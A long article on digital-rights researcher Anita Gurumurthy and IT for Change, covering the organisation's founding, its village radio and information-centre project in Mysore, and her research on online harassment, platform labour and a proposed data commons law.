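# Anita Gurumurthy: founding IT for Change and a career in digital rights

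## Early work and the founding of IT for Change

Anita Gurumurthy is a researcher and advocate on digital policy who works in Bengaluru, India. She is executive director of IT for Change, a non-profit organisation she co-founded in 2000. According to its *ITfC Leadership Team* page, she leads its research and advocacy on the governance of data and AI, the regulation of online platforms and feminist approaches to digital justice. She is known mainly for arguing, in various forms since the early 2000s, that digital technology enters societies that are already unequal, and that women and poorer countries have had little say in how it develops. The argument has reached audiences well outside her own organisation. Her CV, IT for Change's *Anita Gurumurthy* (2021), lists a keynote at the 2020 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, a computer science meeting. *Negotiating the Local/Global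 in Feminist Media Studies* (Silva, Mendes and colleagues, 2011) presents interviews with Gurumurthy and a feminist from Brazil, which two contributors to the journal *Feminist Media Studies* conducted for its tenth anniversary.

Information and communication technologies (ICTs) are tools for storing and exchanging information, such as computers, mobile phones and the internet. The Global South, or "the South", means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which are seen as sharing a weak position in the world economy. Digital rights are human rights as they apply to digital technology, including privacy, expression, access and protection from abuse.

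Gurumurthy's published biographies do not mention her education or her jobs before 2000, and her 2021 CV lists no degrees or earlier employers. Editors' notes printed with her articles show her interests in the first years of IT for Change. In 2006, the journal *Development in Practice* published extracts from her writing with a note describing her as a writer on reproductive health and rights, ICTs and globalisation. According to the note, she also belonged to DAWN (Development Alternatives with Women for a New Era), which brings together feminists from the Global South. *Anita Gurumurthy*, Isis Women's author page for her in a feminist archive, lists much the same subjects.

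Gurumurthy's interest in health was also professional. She was a research consultant on public-private partnerships in health care at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore while already a director of IT for Change, according to the author notes in Gurumurthy, Singh and colleagues (2006), *Gender in the Information Society*. Gita Sen, an economist who worked on health equity and was a founding member of DAWN, held a chair at the same institute. None of the notes records how Gurumurthy came to the institute or to DAWN.

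All this suggests that she came to technology through women's health and development work rather than through engineering or the software industry. This is only an inference, because all of these notes were written after the founding. Internet Policy Review's *Anita Gurumurthy* credits her with more than twenty years of feminist practice, but the page is undated, so it does not show when she began.

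### The founding

According to IT for Change, its founders set it up in 2000 as a not-for-profit society under the Karnataka Societies Registration Act of 1960. Its tax registration allows it to receive grants and donations. Give's *IT for Change*, a profile on a donations platform, also lists 2000 as the founding year and includes a registration number, 301/2000-2001. Charities usually supply such details themselves, so the profile is weak independent confirmation, though an outsider could check the registration number.

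Sources name two founders. Nearly all of Gurumurthy's biographies call her a "founding member", including the Transnational Institute's *Anita Gurumurthy* and Loughborough University's *Anita Gurumurthy*. Both follow IT for Change's own wording closely and add little to it. The other founder is Gurumurthy Kasinathan, who leads the organisation's education work and whom IT for Change's *Directors* page calls "founder and director". That page also lists Parminder Jeet Singh, for many years the third director, but doesn't call him a founder. This is consistent with the author notes in Gurumurthy and colleagues, which put Singh in government service in 2001, when he co-wrote a book on e-governance. He left that service only later. None of these biographies lists the society's other original members.

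An older self-description by IT for Change gives the fullest early account of its purpose. The organisation argued that prevailing ideas about ICTs and development reflected Northern realities, leaned towards free-market thinking and valued technology for its own sake. It said these ideas left out participation, social justice and equity, which it regarded as the ethical basis of development. It also criticised its own allies, saying that development organisations and progressive groups mostly lacked the means to influence where the technology was going. IT for Change called this "a major blind spot" that it aimed to address.

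It is uncertain how far this reflects the founders' thinking in 2000. The text mentions India's Right to Information Act, which dates from 2005, so it was written at least five years after the registration. The 2006 note in *Development in Practice* describes IT for Change more plainly as "a network in India that works on ICT for development issues". The founders may have begun with a general interest in technology and development and developed it into a critique as they worked.

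### The debate over ICTs for development

The field they entered was well funded, and expectations for it were high. The World Bank alone put an estimated one to two billion dollars into ICT projects for development between 2000 and 2002. The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, governments declared that everyone should be able to create, use and share information.

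Much of the practical work went into telecentres, which an article in India Together defined as public places where people can use computers, the internet and other digital technologies. According to the article, the idea had attracted enthusiasm from government, development workers, funders and companies. A village whose households could not afford computers might share a few and use them to get crop prices, health advice or government forms. Chapman and Slaymaker (2002), in *ICTs and Rural Development*, a working paper for the Overseas Development Institute in London, set out how open-access centres of this kind could be expected to add to the resources rural people live on, beginning with "human capital", roughly their skills and health.

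Opinion was unstable, however. Reddi and Vemraju (2005), in *Using ICTs to Bridge the Digital Divide*, compared the literature to a pendulum, with excessive optimism at one end of its swing. There was also a respectable case for leaving gender out altogether. *Information and Communication Technology (ICT) and Gender*, published by the Institute of Social Studies Trust in New Delhi, presented the argument made by defenders of this view, that the technologies are there for anyone, regardless of sex, and that interested women should use them. Some went further and argued that ICTs had disproportionately benefited Indian women compared with men.

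Optimists who did consider women usually focused on jobs. In her talk *Project Development for Expanding Women's Digital Opportunities*, Gurumurthy described the dominant theory as "plugging in". The theory was that women would connect to the global network, find outsourced work, telework or online customers, and so gain a fairer share. She considered this a version of trickle-down economics and called its assumptions shaky, because it relied on new markets to produce equity by themselves.

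### The 2004 report *Gender and ICTs*

*Gender and ICTs* (Gurumurthy, 2004) is her fullest statement from these years. She wrote the 58-page report for BRIDGE, the gender and development information service of the Institute of Development Studies at the University of Sussex. It was the overview in one of BRIDGE's "Cutting Edge Packs", which, according to IT for Change's *Gender and ICTs* page, combined an accessible survey of current thinking on a gender theme with a collection of resources and a short bulletin. She organised the survey around three questions: who benefits from ICTs, who dictates their course, and whether they can serve equality and justice.

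Gurumurthy argued that ICTs are not gender neutral, because existing power relations determine who benefits from them. She opposed the mainstream view that their effects are technical and not social. In her account, most people in the South, especially in rural areas, lacked basic infrastructure, faced high costs, found the internet dominated by English and had seen little evidence that it helped with local problems. These barriers affected women more, because they were less likely to be literate, know English or get computer training. Housework, limits on their freedom to travel and lack of money also held women back, and much of the content was irrelevant to their lives.

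She then turned from the users of ICT to its owners, arguing that powerful corporations and states held strategic control of the field through intellectual property monopolies and growing surveillance of the internet. Women had little ownership and few seats in the companies and government bodies that made the decisions. The Communication Initiative's *Gender and ICTs*, a summary of the report, quotes her view that the whole system ran on "elitist, patriarchal, techno-centric, non-democratic lines". On this view, getting more women online would not be enough, and the aim, in her words, was "transforming the ICT system".

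These two claims differ in strength, and somebody who believes that technology is neutral could accept the one about barriers while rejecting the one about the system. On that view, if women cannot read or may not travel to the next village, the fault and the remedy lie with schools and customs, not with the computer. To answer this, she has to argue that some of the barriers are part of the technology as people build and sell it. Even if every girl in India finished school, the language of the content, the price of software under intellectual property law and the membership of the bodies that write the rules would not change. That argument seems right about language and price, but it is less persuasive about literacy or housework, which kept women from many things besides computers.

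Figures from the period confirm that use was unequal. *Pro-Poor ICT Policies and Practices*, a chapter from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, cites 2005 research in which women made up less than a quarter of internet users in India, less than a fifth in Nepal and under a tenth in Guinea and Djibouti. These figures cast doubt on the claim that Indian women had gained more than men, at least in internet use, but they don't show whether the system's design was to blame.

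*ICT Initiatives, Women and Work in Developing Countries*, a University of Manchester study, compared a technology park and a women's programme in the same South Indian state. The park's planners had paid no attention to gender, while the programme's planners had built it around women, and the results for women were opposite. This supports Gurumurthy's view that a technology project's design affects who gains from it. However, the study covers only two cases from one state, and its teaching guide includes a question for students about whether general conclusions can rest on so little evidence.

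### Telecentres and recommendations

In 2003, before the BRIDGE report, Gurumurthy and R. Sarkar wrote a paper for IT for Change on telecentre projects and poverty relief. In the 2004 report she gave telecentres a separate box, "Telecentres: Some Myths", which *Development in Practice* reprinted. In it she challenged three common assertions that she believed often led projects into trouble. She warned that the same mistakes threatened any investment in information exchange with poor or less powerful groups, not only work with women or village internet centres.

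Because of the barriers she lists, a centre that is open to all can still fail most of the women around it. A woman may need permission to go, free time, and enough English to follow what is on the screen, and shared computers don't provide any of these. IT for Change ran its own village project in Mysore district with the women's organisation Mahila Samakhya. IT for Change says the project used radio and video because many people in the area could not read.

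The report also describes women who had used ICTs to exchange information, organise and gain power over their own lives. In a later paper for IT for Change's *Gender Equality*, Gurumurthy wrote that ICTs tend both to democratise and to centralise resources and power. She saw which tendency prevails as a political matter, so her 2004 recommendations were more about politics and institutions than equipment.

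Her main proposal was a dual strategy taken from the Beijing Declaration and Platform for Action, which governments adopted at the 1995 UN women's conference. Policymakers should consider gender in all ICT policy, an approach called mainstreaming, and also run programmes aimed specifically at women. The Communication Initiative quotes several further proposals. Policies and programmes should leave room for trial and error and for different social groups to take part. Civil society organisations committed to gender equality should build up their own expertise, lobby governments and companies, and join in ICT policymaking at home and internationally. A bottom-up culture of making and using technology should go together with a re-engineering of the global system.

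Gurumurthy had described a field dominated by powerful companies and states, but she then called on all the actors in it to work in "coordination, cooperation and collaboration". It is hard to see why those who gain from this arrangement would help to undo it unless civil society puts enough pressure on them. Her advice to lobby and build constituencies implies as much, and it relies heavily on feminist organisations that had so far shown limited interest in the subject.

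IT for Change tried to raise that interest. On 18 and 19 April 2005, before the Tunis half of the UN summit, it held a seminar in Bengaluru with DAWN and the Centre for Public Policy at the Indian Institute of Management. In the preface to the resulting book, Gurumurthy and colleagues explained that Southern feminists with experience of global negotiations had been at the margins of the summit's first half, and that many South Asian activists and scholars were still new to the process. They also warned readers not to expect the papers to agree. Chandni Joshi of UNIFEM, the UN women's fund, wrote in the foreword that the seminar's recommendations had influenced the text agreed in Tunis. UNIFEM had helped pay for the seminar, so her assessment was not independent.

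In the *Feminist Media Studies* interview, Gurumurthy used the UN's Broadband Commission to illustrate her question about who dictates the course of ICTs. She told Silva and colleagues that one of its co-chairs owned companies with 80 percent of a country's landline infrastructure and close to 90 percent of its wireless infrastructure, and that the commission's report called for lower taxes on broadband. She also criticised feminist research, which she said "has not really done much for shaping women's relationship with ICTs". The few women's organisations in the field had mostly trained women to use the tools and produce content, which she considered an important first step. She thought many feminists who worked on media still saw the issue as one of images and representation, as they had in Beijing in 1995.

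## How IT for Change works and who she works with

IT for Change tries out uses of technology with village women's groups and government schools, researches the digital economy, and lobbies governments and the UN. In an undated annual report, its directors wrote that their field still lacked a basic vocabulary and that the common purpose of these activities was to help supply one. The organisation describes Prakriye, its field centre in Mysore district, as a place to work out an alternative to mainstream ICT projects in practice, rather than only criticise them.

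IT for Change still combines fieldwork with research and advocacy. Its *Note From The Directors 2024-25* (2025) lists internet-equipped centres for rural women and media labs for girls alongside research on labour platforms and advocacy in UN negotiations. The staff wrote at length about Mahiti Manthana, the project with village women that began in 2005, so it is the easiest project from which to judge how far the fieldwork shapes the other work.

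### Mahiti Manthana

The name means roughly "information churn". IT for Change's partner was the Karnataka branch of Mahila Samakhya, a programme that India's Department of Education launched in the late 1980s to organise poor and low-caste women into village groups called sanghas. *We speak, as we are* (Gurumurthy and Nandini C, 2012), a draft evaluation of the project, reports that the government wanted the programme to cover more villages with fewer staff and was preparing to withdraw from older districts such as Mysore. The groups had learned mainly through staff visits. IT for Change thought radio, video and village information centres could help them keep learning from one another after the visits stopped.

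The UN Development Programme (UNDP) paid for the work. According to IT for Change's *Mahiti Manthana*, it ran from 2005 to 2009 in three blocks of the district. Mahila Samakhya had 248 groups in 170 villages there. In late 2005, project staff and sociology students asked women in 19 of the villages 183 questions. Most of the women were Dalits, members of castes that others treat as the lowest, and most could not read. Almost all worked for daily wages of 25 to 30 rupees. The survey showed that information tended to reach only the few women in leadership posts.

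The partners started with radio. In December 2005 they held a five-day workshop on radio skills for village women, which eGov's *Developing Community Radio Skills for women in villages of Mysore* describes as a first step towards making radio part of the project. A weekly half-hour programme, *Kelu Sakhi* ("Listen, my friend"), went on air in late November 2006 on a university FM station. eGov's *Women's Voices on Air* describes a festive crowd of women in one of the villages that week. The staff chose nine o'clock on Mondays because the groups met at eight to collect savings and could stay to listen together. Scripts mixed three local dialects, and the characters' names did not reveal their caste. Attempts to recruit scriptwriters and form a joint radio committee both failed, so for a long time IT for Change's own staff wrote and presented the programme.

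The project also produced about 20 films, on subjects such as bank loans, village council committees and menstruation. The staff hoped that groups would choose and discuss films without outside help, but this happened in only two villages, and only occasionally. One of the most popular films showed women ploughing, driving a cart and splitting firewood. At one training session, some viewers asked irritably whether they were now supposed to do these jobs on top of their housework, and the trainer could not explain the film's point well. Gurumurthy and Nandini C concluded that film-makers need to work with the people who will use a film to decide how to teach with it.

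The information centres faced the barriers to women's use of telecentres that Gurumurthy had described in 2004. IT for Change insisted on putting each centre in the Dalit part of the village. A committee of women from the local groups managed the centre and set the charges, and a young woman called a *sakhi* ("friend") collected information from government offices. Sakhis were hard to find. Some Dalit families would not let their daughters walk into upper-caste areas, some upper-caste families would not let theirs into Dalit areas, and men pressed for boys to have the job. IT for Change opened five village centres, but by 2012 only two were active. The others had closed because sakhis resigned or the women's groups quarrelled over management.

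Where the centres survived, women described specific benefits. One said that getting an application drafted or a photocopy made used to take more than two days and a trip to the block town that cost 25 rupees, about a day's wage at the time of the 2005 survey. Another listed widows' pensions, irrigation pipes and free saplings. IT for Change's *Directors' Report* describes how Dalit women who ran a centre surveyed their village to show that it had children eligible for pre-school, then used the results to bargain with officials for facilities.

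### The evidence on results

The evaluation is based on interviews with 18 women. Six knew nothing of the project, six knew the radio programme and films, and six knew these and also had a working centre in their village. All twelve women who knew the project said that their savings meetings dealt with more than money, compared with only two of the six who did not.

This difference is suggestive, but the project may not have caused it. Women who had never heard of a programme broadcast across the district may have belonged to less active groups. The project's own team also chose and interviewed the women. They had planned 30 interviews but did fewer because it took so long to find women who had not heard of the project. That difficulty suggests that the radio programme reached many of its intended listeners. Interviewees readily described the effects of the centres but had less to say about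 radio and video, so the evaluators drew partly on the project staff's accounts for those.

One outside account comes from AL, who wrote for the news service of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of groups working on ICTs. AL reported that many husbands objected less to their wives' meetings once they had heard them on the radio. APC later helped fund IT for Change, so it was not a fully independent source.

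The UNDP money ended in 2009. IT for Change had been trying to hand everything over to Mahila Samakhya since mid-2008, but four years later the handover was still incomplete because Mahila Samakhya was busy meeting government targets for literacy and school enrolment. IT for Change had argued from the start that a village centre should not be judged by its income, because poor users could not pay for every benefit they received, and that public money was justified if the benefits were large enough. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves a centre dependent on finding a public funder.

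India's Ministry of Women and Child Development had taken on that role by 2014, according to IT for Change (2014). In its *ITfC Annual Report 2013-14*, IT for Change said it expected a national scheme for women-run centres to take Prakriye's work forward. In December 2026 the organisation's staff list, *ITfC Team*, still included an employee in charge of the village centres.

### From the villages to her writing

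In *Digitising a Feminist Stratagem*, Gurumurthy, Singh and colleagues (2010) wrote that people often asked them whether the village women in the project made the programmes and edited the films themselves. They answered "both yes and no". Some women learned to record and direct, and one shot a film about a trip to New Delhi, but IT for Change's staff did the editing. Gurumurthy and her co-authors thought this mattered less than the debates between staff and village women over how to portray an issue. They have a point, because a woman can learn to use a camera and still have no say in what a film is about. But as editors, the staff still decided what to leave out of the films.

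The article reports that families went on marrying off girls below the legal age and paying dowries. Transnational companies were also recruiting sangha women as insurance agents, which drew them away from their work as local leaders. Gurumurthy and colleagues concluded that building local alternatives had to go together with opposing large corporate and state systems that take power away from local people. This conclusion connects the village work to Gurumurthy's later research on the platform economy, the work and trade organised through companies' online platforms.

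In the 2012 evaluation, Gurumurthy and Nandini C generalized this idea, arguing that people who want to change a village have to understand forces well beyond it. Their case supports this, because nobody could have learned why staff visits in Mysore became rarer by studying the villages alone. The decline was partly due to priorities set in national five-year plans.

IT for Change also lists a 2012 study of state-run "community knowledge centres" for rural Karnataka, and Women-gov, a project on marginalised women and local government in India, Brazil and South Africa. By 2021 Gurumurthy was leading work on principles to make the digital systems of India's National Rural Livelihoods Mission respond to women's needs.

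One episode from the centres also resembles her later work on data. Two centres had surveyed every household in their villages, and a government health worker asked for a copy of the information on children and pregnant women. The women's committee gave it to her free and decided to charge the next time. In 2020 Gurumurthy and Parminder Jeet Singh published a policy brief calling for a law on data commons, arrangements in which people hold and govern data as a shared resource. The committee had been doing something like this on a very small scale. The experience may have influenced the brief, but that is only a guess.

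### Leadership and colleagues

Gurumurthy's full title is executive director and senior fellow for research and policy engagement. She manages research and does much of it herself. The 2021 CV published by IT for Change lists her as lead researcher, coordinator or programme lead on all six projects then under way. Other people run the rest of the organisation. According to IT for Change, Aparna Kalley heads the work on gender and digital empowerment and Chinmayi Arakali heads communications. Both were field researchers on Mahiti Manthana. Technology, finance and personnel have separate heads.

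A small part of the organisation produces the research for which Gurumurthy is best known. Of the 61 employees on the December 2026 staff list, nine, including her, have titles in research and policy engagement, while at least a dozen work on education.

Gurumurthy Kasinathan, the co-founder who runs the education work, previously worked for a management consultancy and for Oracle Financial Services, where he ran global software projects. He then worked for the Azim Premji Foundation, which placed him in a policy unit of Karnataka's education department. At IT for Change he has worked on teacher training, curriculum design and open educational resources (teaching materials that anyone may reuse). He argues for "Public EdTech", educational technology under public ownership and democratic control. He sees the problems that AI brings to schools as part of a wider shift of education onto companies'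 platforms.

Singh linked the fieldwork to internet policy. According to an older directors' page from IT for Change, he helped set up Prakriye and led it for many years. He also contributed to an Indian government report on what public bodies should disclose without being asked, and led a study of rural knowledge centres for a Karnataka state commission.

He was a special adviser to the chair of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that makes no binding decisions. He also sat on two working groups of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, one on improving the IGF and the other on "enhanced cooperation", the UN's term for governments working together on internet policy. He was the first elected co-coordinator of the Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus and a key organiser of the Just Net Coalition.

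The older page lists both Singh and Gurumurthy as executive director. It is undated but mentions an appointment of hers from 2017, so it dates from that year or later. By December 2026 Singh was on neither the leadership page nor the staff list. IT for Change does not explain on these pages when or why his role changed, or what he does now. The 2020 policy brief shows he was still writing with Gurumurthy that year.

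Nandini Chami, the deputy director, has a master's degree in community development from the Tata Institute of Social Sciences. She works on digital rights, development and the economics and politics of women's rights. She also advises Prakriye, including on training for women's rights groups, and she is presumably the "Nandini C" of the 2012 evaluation. Chami co-wrote 13 of the 22 recent book chapters, reports, journal articles and policy briefs on Gurumurthy's 2021 CV, far more than any other co-author.

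Deepti Bharthur co-wrote four of the 22, including studies of platform labour and tourism, but is no longer on the staff list. Sadhana Sanjay co-wrote two on digital labour. She has a background in law and is now a research and policy lead, working on labour, algorithmic management and digital trade.

### Staff and funding

IT for Change had 53 staff in March 2024 and reported more than 55 a year later. In both years women made up over 60 percent of the staff and held eight of the twelve senior posts. Research outputs fell from 24 to 11 between the two years, while policy briefs rose from 29 to 38 and media articles from 40 to 62. This may mean the organisation put more effort into advocacy, but the totals are a rough guide because a long study and a short paper each count as one output.

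Neither of these reports includes income or spending. IT for Change's published accounts for 2016–17 show receipts of about 15.0 million rupees, somewhat over 220,000 US dollars at the time, and spending of about 13.4 million rupees. These accounts are too old to show the current size of the budget. One line in them, equal to 15 percent of spending, covers several funders, including the Commonwealth of Learning, APC and an Indian government programme for secondary schools.

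Other support has been for individual projects. The trade magazine Dataquest named the Indian government and the Commonwealth of Learning's Asian media centre as supporters of Mahiti Manthana alongside UNDP. UNICEF funded a related project with adolescent girls. The Dutch government supports the alliance under which Gurumurthy coordinated a programme on the digital economy. She has also advised the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations on their strategies, though that does not show that either funds her organisation.

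The 2023–24 and 2024–25 reports do not mention any criticism of the funding, or any reply to it, but they describe tighter financial controls, including regular internal audits, a yearly budget and new rules on who may approve spending. The 2012 evaluation suggests that IT for Change could at that time criticise governments freely while taking government money. Gurumurthy and Nandini C wrote that the central government's planners had pushed Mahila Samakhya towards numerical targets and away from helping women to learn and act together. Within two years, another central ministry was supporting the village centres.

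## Her research on gender, platforms, data and AI

In 2004 Gurumurthy asked what kept women in the Global South from using ICTs. The large studies she led from 2017 onwards examined people who already used these technologies, often every day, and the companies that collected their data.

### Online violence against young women

For *Born digital, Born free?*, Gurumurthy, Vasudevan and Chami (2019) surveyed 881 college women aged 19 to 23 in the southern Indian states of Karnataka, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They also held 14 focus groups and 44 interviews. According to IT for Change's page on the study, the students at the six sites filled in the questionnaires themselves, and the interviewees included police officers, women's rights lawyers and counsellors. The Web Foundation, a charity co-founded by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, supported the project.

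IT for Change's executive summary (2019) reports that 326 of the 881 women, or 37 percent, had faced harassment, abuse or unwanted behaviour online, nine in ten of them more than once. Over three-quarters of the 326 had received abuse aimed at them as women. Much of it was about their bodies, with 31 percent reporting bullying about their shape and 22 percent about their skin colour. Dalit women also faced insults about caste. More than 80 percent had experienced some form of sexual harassment. The most common form was one person repeatedly contacting them to demand a sexual relationship (44 percent), followed by leaks of personal information or fake profiles (39 percent).

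Only 10 percent of them went to the police for help, and 13 percent to their college. More than half did not turn to parents or relatives, and nearly half of that group feared their family would take away their phone or laptop. Nearly 40 percent cut back their use of devices and deleted their social media accounts. Harassment can therefore bring back the problem Gurumurthy wrote about in 2004, because a woman who has a phone may lose it or stop using it.

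The survey covered only college students, so the 37 percent is not a rate for all young women in the region. "Unwanted behaviour" can also mean anything from an unwelcome message to a threat. The low number of complaints is harder to dismiss, and the interviews help explain it. Many colleges lacked the sexual harassment committees that the law requires, and women expected the police to be insensitive.

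Police who did take up a case tended to use obscenity law, which punishes indecent material whether or not the woman in it agreed to its circulation. Gurumurthy and her co-authors wanted a new sexual harassment law based on privacy, consent and dignity, which would cover stalking, leaks of personal details and the sharing of intimate images without consent. They also wanted to add gender and sexual orientation to two hate speech sections of the Indian Penal Code, which India replaced in 2024, and to have courts consider harm to dignity as well as incitement to violence. Under their proposals, platform companies would have a binding duty of care towards users, and an independent regulator could penalise senior managers who neglected it.

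A dignity test gives officials a good deal of discretion, and the same study describes police who blame victims. The authors recognized part of this problem, calling it a "Catch 22" that companies go unpunished while stronger state powers, such as tracing who first sent a message, threaten everyone's liberties. They asked for a carefully balanced system but did not specify its details.

They also blamed the platforms' design, arguing that companies promote whatever gets clicks and so reward conventional femininity and male aggression. None of the survey figures compares platforms with different designs, so this part of the argument rests mainly on theory. There is firmer support for their complaint that governments tended to reduce women's digital rights to "bridging the access gap", as though getting women online were enough.

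### The platform studies of 2017–19

Gurumurthy was also leading a larger project on how platforms make money and who loses by it. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public funder, supported it. An open call in August 2017 drew 62 applications from 32 countries. *Platform Planet* (Gurumurthy, Bharthur and colleagues, 2019) brought together the resulting 12 studies, which covered 14 countries. Ten looked at particular industries, such as ride-hailing, tourism and care work, and two reviewed the law in Britain and in three European Union countries. The teams worked from a common framework but chose their own methods, from surveys to ethnography. IT for Change then compared the reports for shared themes and drew on five commissioned essays.

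The main finding by Gurumurthy and her colleagues was that platforms gain an "intelligence premium" by using data from every transaction they handle to attract and steer more of them. Large industrial firms had an advantage because they could produce cheaply, and large platforms have the further advantage of detailed information about other businesses. In their example, Amazon studies sales by independent traders on its site and then undercuts them with its own brands.

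The case studies show how this affected people with little bargaining power. In China, ride-hailing and delivery companies tracked workers in real time and used rewards and penalties to sort them into ranks. In the Philippines, the domestic workers' law did not protect cleaners who found work through apps, because it covered only full-time staff. In the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, over 70 percent of places to stay were on TripAdvisor. Hotel workers there got no share of the extra business, but they earned less when bad reviews drove guests away. Women who officially ran tourist businesses mostly left the online side to their husbands or sons.

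Some findings fit the general argument less well. South African drivers preferred Uber to its competitor Taxify, although Uber took a higher commission. Uber limited the number of drivers and how long each could drive, to 12 hours a day. Its customers also tended to pay by card, which mattered to drivers who risked robbery if they carried cash.

Gurumurthy and Bharthur did the Indian study themselves and chose three farm platforms. Ekgaon is a social enterprise, Ninjacart is a for-profit company that connects farmers to buyers, and e-NAM is the government's national trading portal for crops. Farmers gained from both Ekgaon and Ninjacart. Their experience of e-NAM was mixed, partly because traders were reluctant to use it. It also lacked the storage, transport and credit that traders and commission agents had always supplied.

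Public ownership did not guarantee a good result, and a private company could help farmers if it understood their circumstances. The project's framework sorts platforms by who owns them, who controls the data and algorithms, and who receives the value, and includes a warning that a state-owned platform may still be undemocratic.

The conclusions are gloomier than some of the cases. They describe "data dispossession on a planetary scale", meaning that companies take over and sell the record of everyday life. Twelve cases can show how this happens but not how often, especially when the project set out to protect the economy from "inequality, injustice and exclusion".

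Gurumurthy and colleagues proposed a new legal category for workers, "dependent self-employment", with its own protections. It would help people whom courts now treat as independent businesses, but it could hurt those who might otherwise have won full employee status, since companies would have a cheaper category to put them in.

Gurumurthy, Chami and Bharthur returned to labour in a 2021 report for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. The catalogue of the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library (2021) describes a study of how platform workers organise and what businesses they might run instead. The study covered local services, remote online tasks and e-commerce. The researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed academics, union representatives, members of the cooperative movement and ILO staff. These interviewees know a lot about strategy but are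 a less direct source on what ordinary workers earn or want.

One popular answer to companies such as Uber is the platform cooperative, an app that its workers or users own together. *Digital Economy and Data Governance*, a chapter of an IT for Change annual report, summarised the ILO study's argument that poorer countries could not simply import the Northern version. Northern cooperatives were typically very local and "data-shy", making little use of data. The study argued that Southern cooperatives should pool their data and use it under ethical rules. This follows from the intelligence premium, because a cooperative that doesn't learn from its transactions has to compete with companies that do.

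### Who captures the value of data

Gurumurthy, Chami and colleagues (2020) gave the fullest version of the economic argument in *Unskewing the Data Value Chain*, a research agenda supported by the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. They drew mostly on other people's figures, especially UNCTAD's.

Gurumurthy, Bharthur and colleagues (2020) began with how data becomes valuable. Their background paper for the project divided the process into four layers, an idea they took from Singh. The bottom layer is the data itself. Above it are the cloud computers that store and process it, the "intelligence" that companies extract from it, and the services they sell to consumers.

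The Indian food delivery company Swiggy was one of their examples. It collected data on orders, menus and customers' tastes from the restaurants that used its app. It then used this data to open delivery-only kitchens that competed with those restaurants, in many cases at lower prices.

A company that controls several layers can do this in one industry after another. Amazon's cloud business had about 40 percent of the world market, and even Netflix, its rival in video streaming, depended on it. Gurumurthy and her co-authors cited UNCTAD's finding that value is concentrated at the two ends of the chain, in research and data at the start and market knowledge at the end. Manufacturing and routine services, the roles open to many developing countries, are in the middle and earn little. American and Chinese firms accounted for 90 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms,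 while Africa and Latin America together accounted for 1 percent.

The authors argued that existing rules protect this arrangement. Trade agreements increasingly require countries to let data leave freely and forbid them from demanding a company's source code. Tax systems rely on a company having a physical office, which a digital company may not need. Competition authorities often overlook data. When the ride-hailing company Grab took over Uber's Indonesian business, the regulator did not assess the data that came with it.

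They proposed remedies that went well beyond fines, including Singh's proposal to make the largest companies choose between selling cloud intelligence services and running businesses that collect data. They wanted research into a global competition authority and into taxes on companies with a "significant economic presence" in a country, even if those companies had no office there. They also argued that developing countries should build their own broadband, cloud services and AI, working together where one country is too small.

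The figures show that the digital economy is concentrated, but not how much of this is due to data. American and Chinese companies also had huge home markets, early starts and plenty of investors. The background paper also mentions that the Chinese state kept foreign competitors out while its own companies grew. Few countries could do the same. In *Platform Planet*, Gurumurthy and colleagues had observed that India could bargain over its data because it had 600 million internet users, while African governments had far less leverage.

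In the 2020 paper, Gurumurthy also explains why she does not think privacy law is enough. A drug company can now work from the digital sequence of a plant's genes without collecting the plant, which lets it avoid the international rules that would require it to get the local community's consent and share the benefits. The community loses something even though nobody's personal privacy has been invaded. Gurumurthy and her co-authors thought the same could happen with data about soil, traffic or a whole town's habits, and that only some form of collective right would prevent it.

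### A law for a data commons

Singh and Gurumurthy (2020) had already outlined such a right that January in *Data Sharing Requires a Data Commons Framework Law*. Britain, France, India and other countries had published AI strategies that relied on companies to share data with domestic businesses. Singh and Gurumurthy asked why those companies would give away exclusive data when it was their chief advantage.

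They proposed changing who holds the rights. They defined "community data" as data about groups of people, their belongings or their natural surroundings that does not identify individuals. The category excluded personal data, which identifies someone; public data, which government agencies produce; and private data, which arises within a company. They wanted the law to treat community data as a common resource, like a forest or pasture, and drew on Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage such resources.

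Under their proposed National and Community Data (Protection and Sharing) Act, the community would own this data, meaning it would have the main say over its use and the first claim on its value. A trustee would act for the community. For a geographic community, the trustee could be the nearest unit of government. Companies would become custodians of the data they collected. An independent National Data Trust would settle disputes and decide what data companies had to share and on what terms.

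Suppose, for example, that a company offers farmers in one district a free advice app that records their names, phone numbers, soil conditions, sowing dates and any pests. The Act would not cover the names and phone numbers, because they are personal data. The company's payroll records are private. The soil, sowing and pest records for the district as a whole, without names, are community data, and the district council might be the trustee.

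A local start-up now wants the pest records to build a warning service. The Trust could order the company to share the raw records for free. It could let the company charge a fair and reasonable price for records the company had cleaned and mapped, and a very small company might get easier terms. The company's own forecasts might stay private, though Singh and Gurumurthy did not settle when processed data stops belonging to the community. None of this would apply until the authorities had written rules for farm data, so the company could carry on as usual until then without breaking the Act.

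The proposal addresses a problem Gurumurthy and Bharthur had found in Indian farming, where multinationals held much of the private data and the rest was scattered among small firms. But it is not obvious who "the community" is. A landowner, a tenant and a labourer may want different things from a map of crop yields, particularly if a lender or a land buyer can also see it. *Unskewing the Data Value Chain* lists the boundaries and overlapping claims of communities among the questions that still needed research.

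Removing names does not always protect people. If a village has only one large orchard, everyone knows whose harvest the figures describe. A bank could use anonymous data to refuse loans to the whole village. Gurumurthy and colleagues accepted that anonymous data can damage "group privacy". One of their five principles for community data was that the community must give informed consent before anyone uses the data. They left the question of how thousands of people would give or refuse consent together for further research.

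The role of the state seems to me the most serious weakness.

The draft gives the nation "overall controlling rights" over data generated within it and lets a government body act as trustee. An official who wanted crop data for tax or policing could then be asking another official for permission. As safeguards, Singh and Gurumurthy propose a properly constituted body for each trustee and an independent National Data Trust, but they do not explain who would appoint the Trust's members. The later five principles improve on this by allowing non-profit trusts to take part in governance.

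Companies might also collect less data if they had to share it. Singh and Gurumurthy anticipated this and suggested incentives, including exclusive use for a limited period. They also thought companies would benefit from clearer law. Whether this would be enough depends on how long the exclusive period lasted and how much the Trust took, which the outline leaves to later rules.

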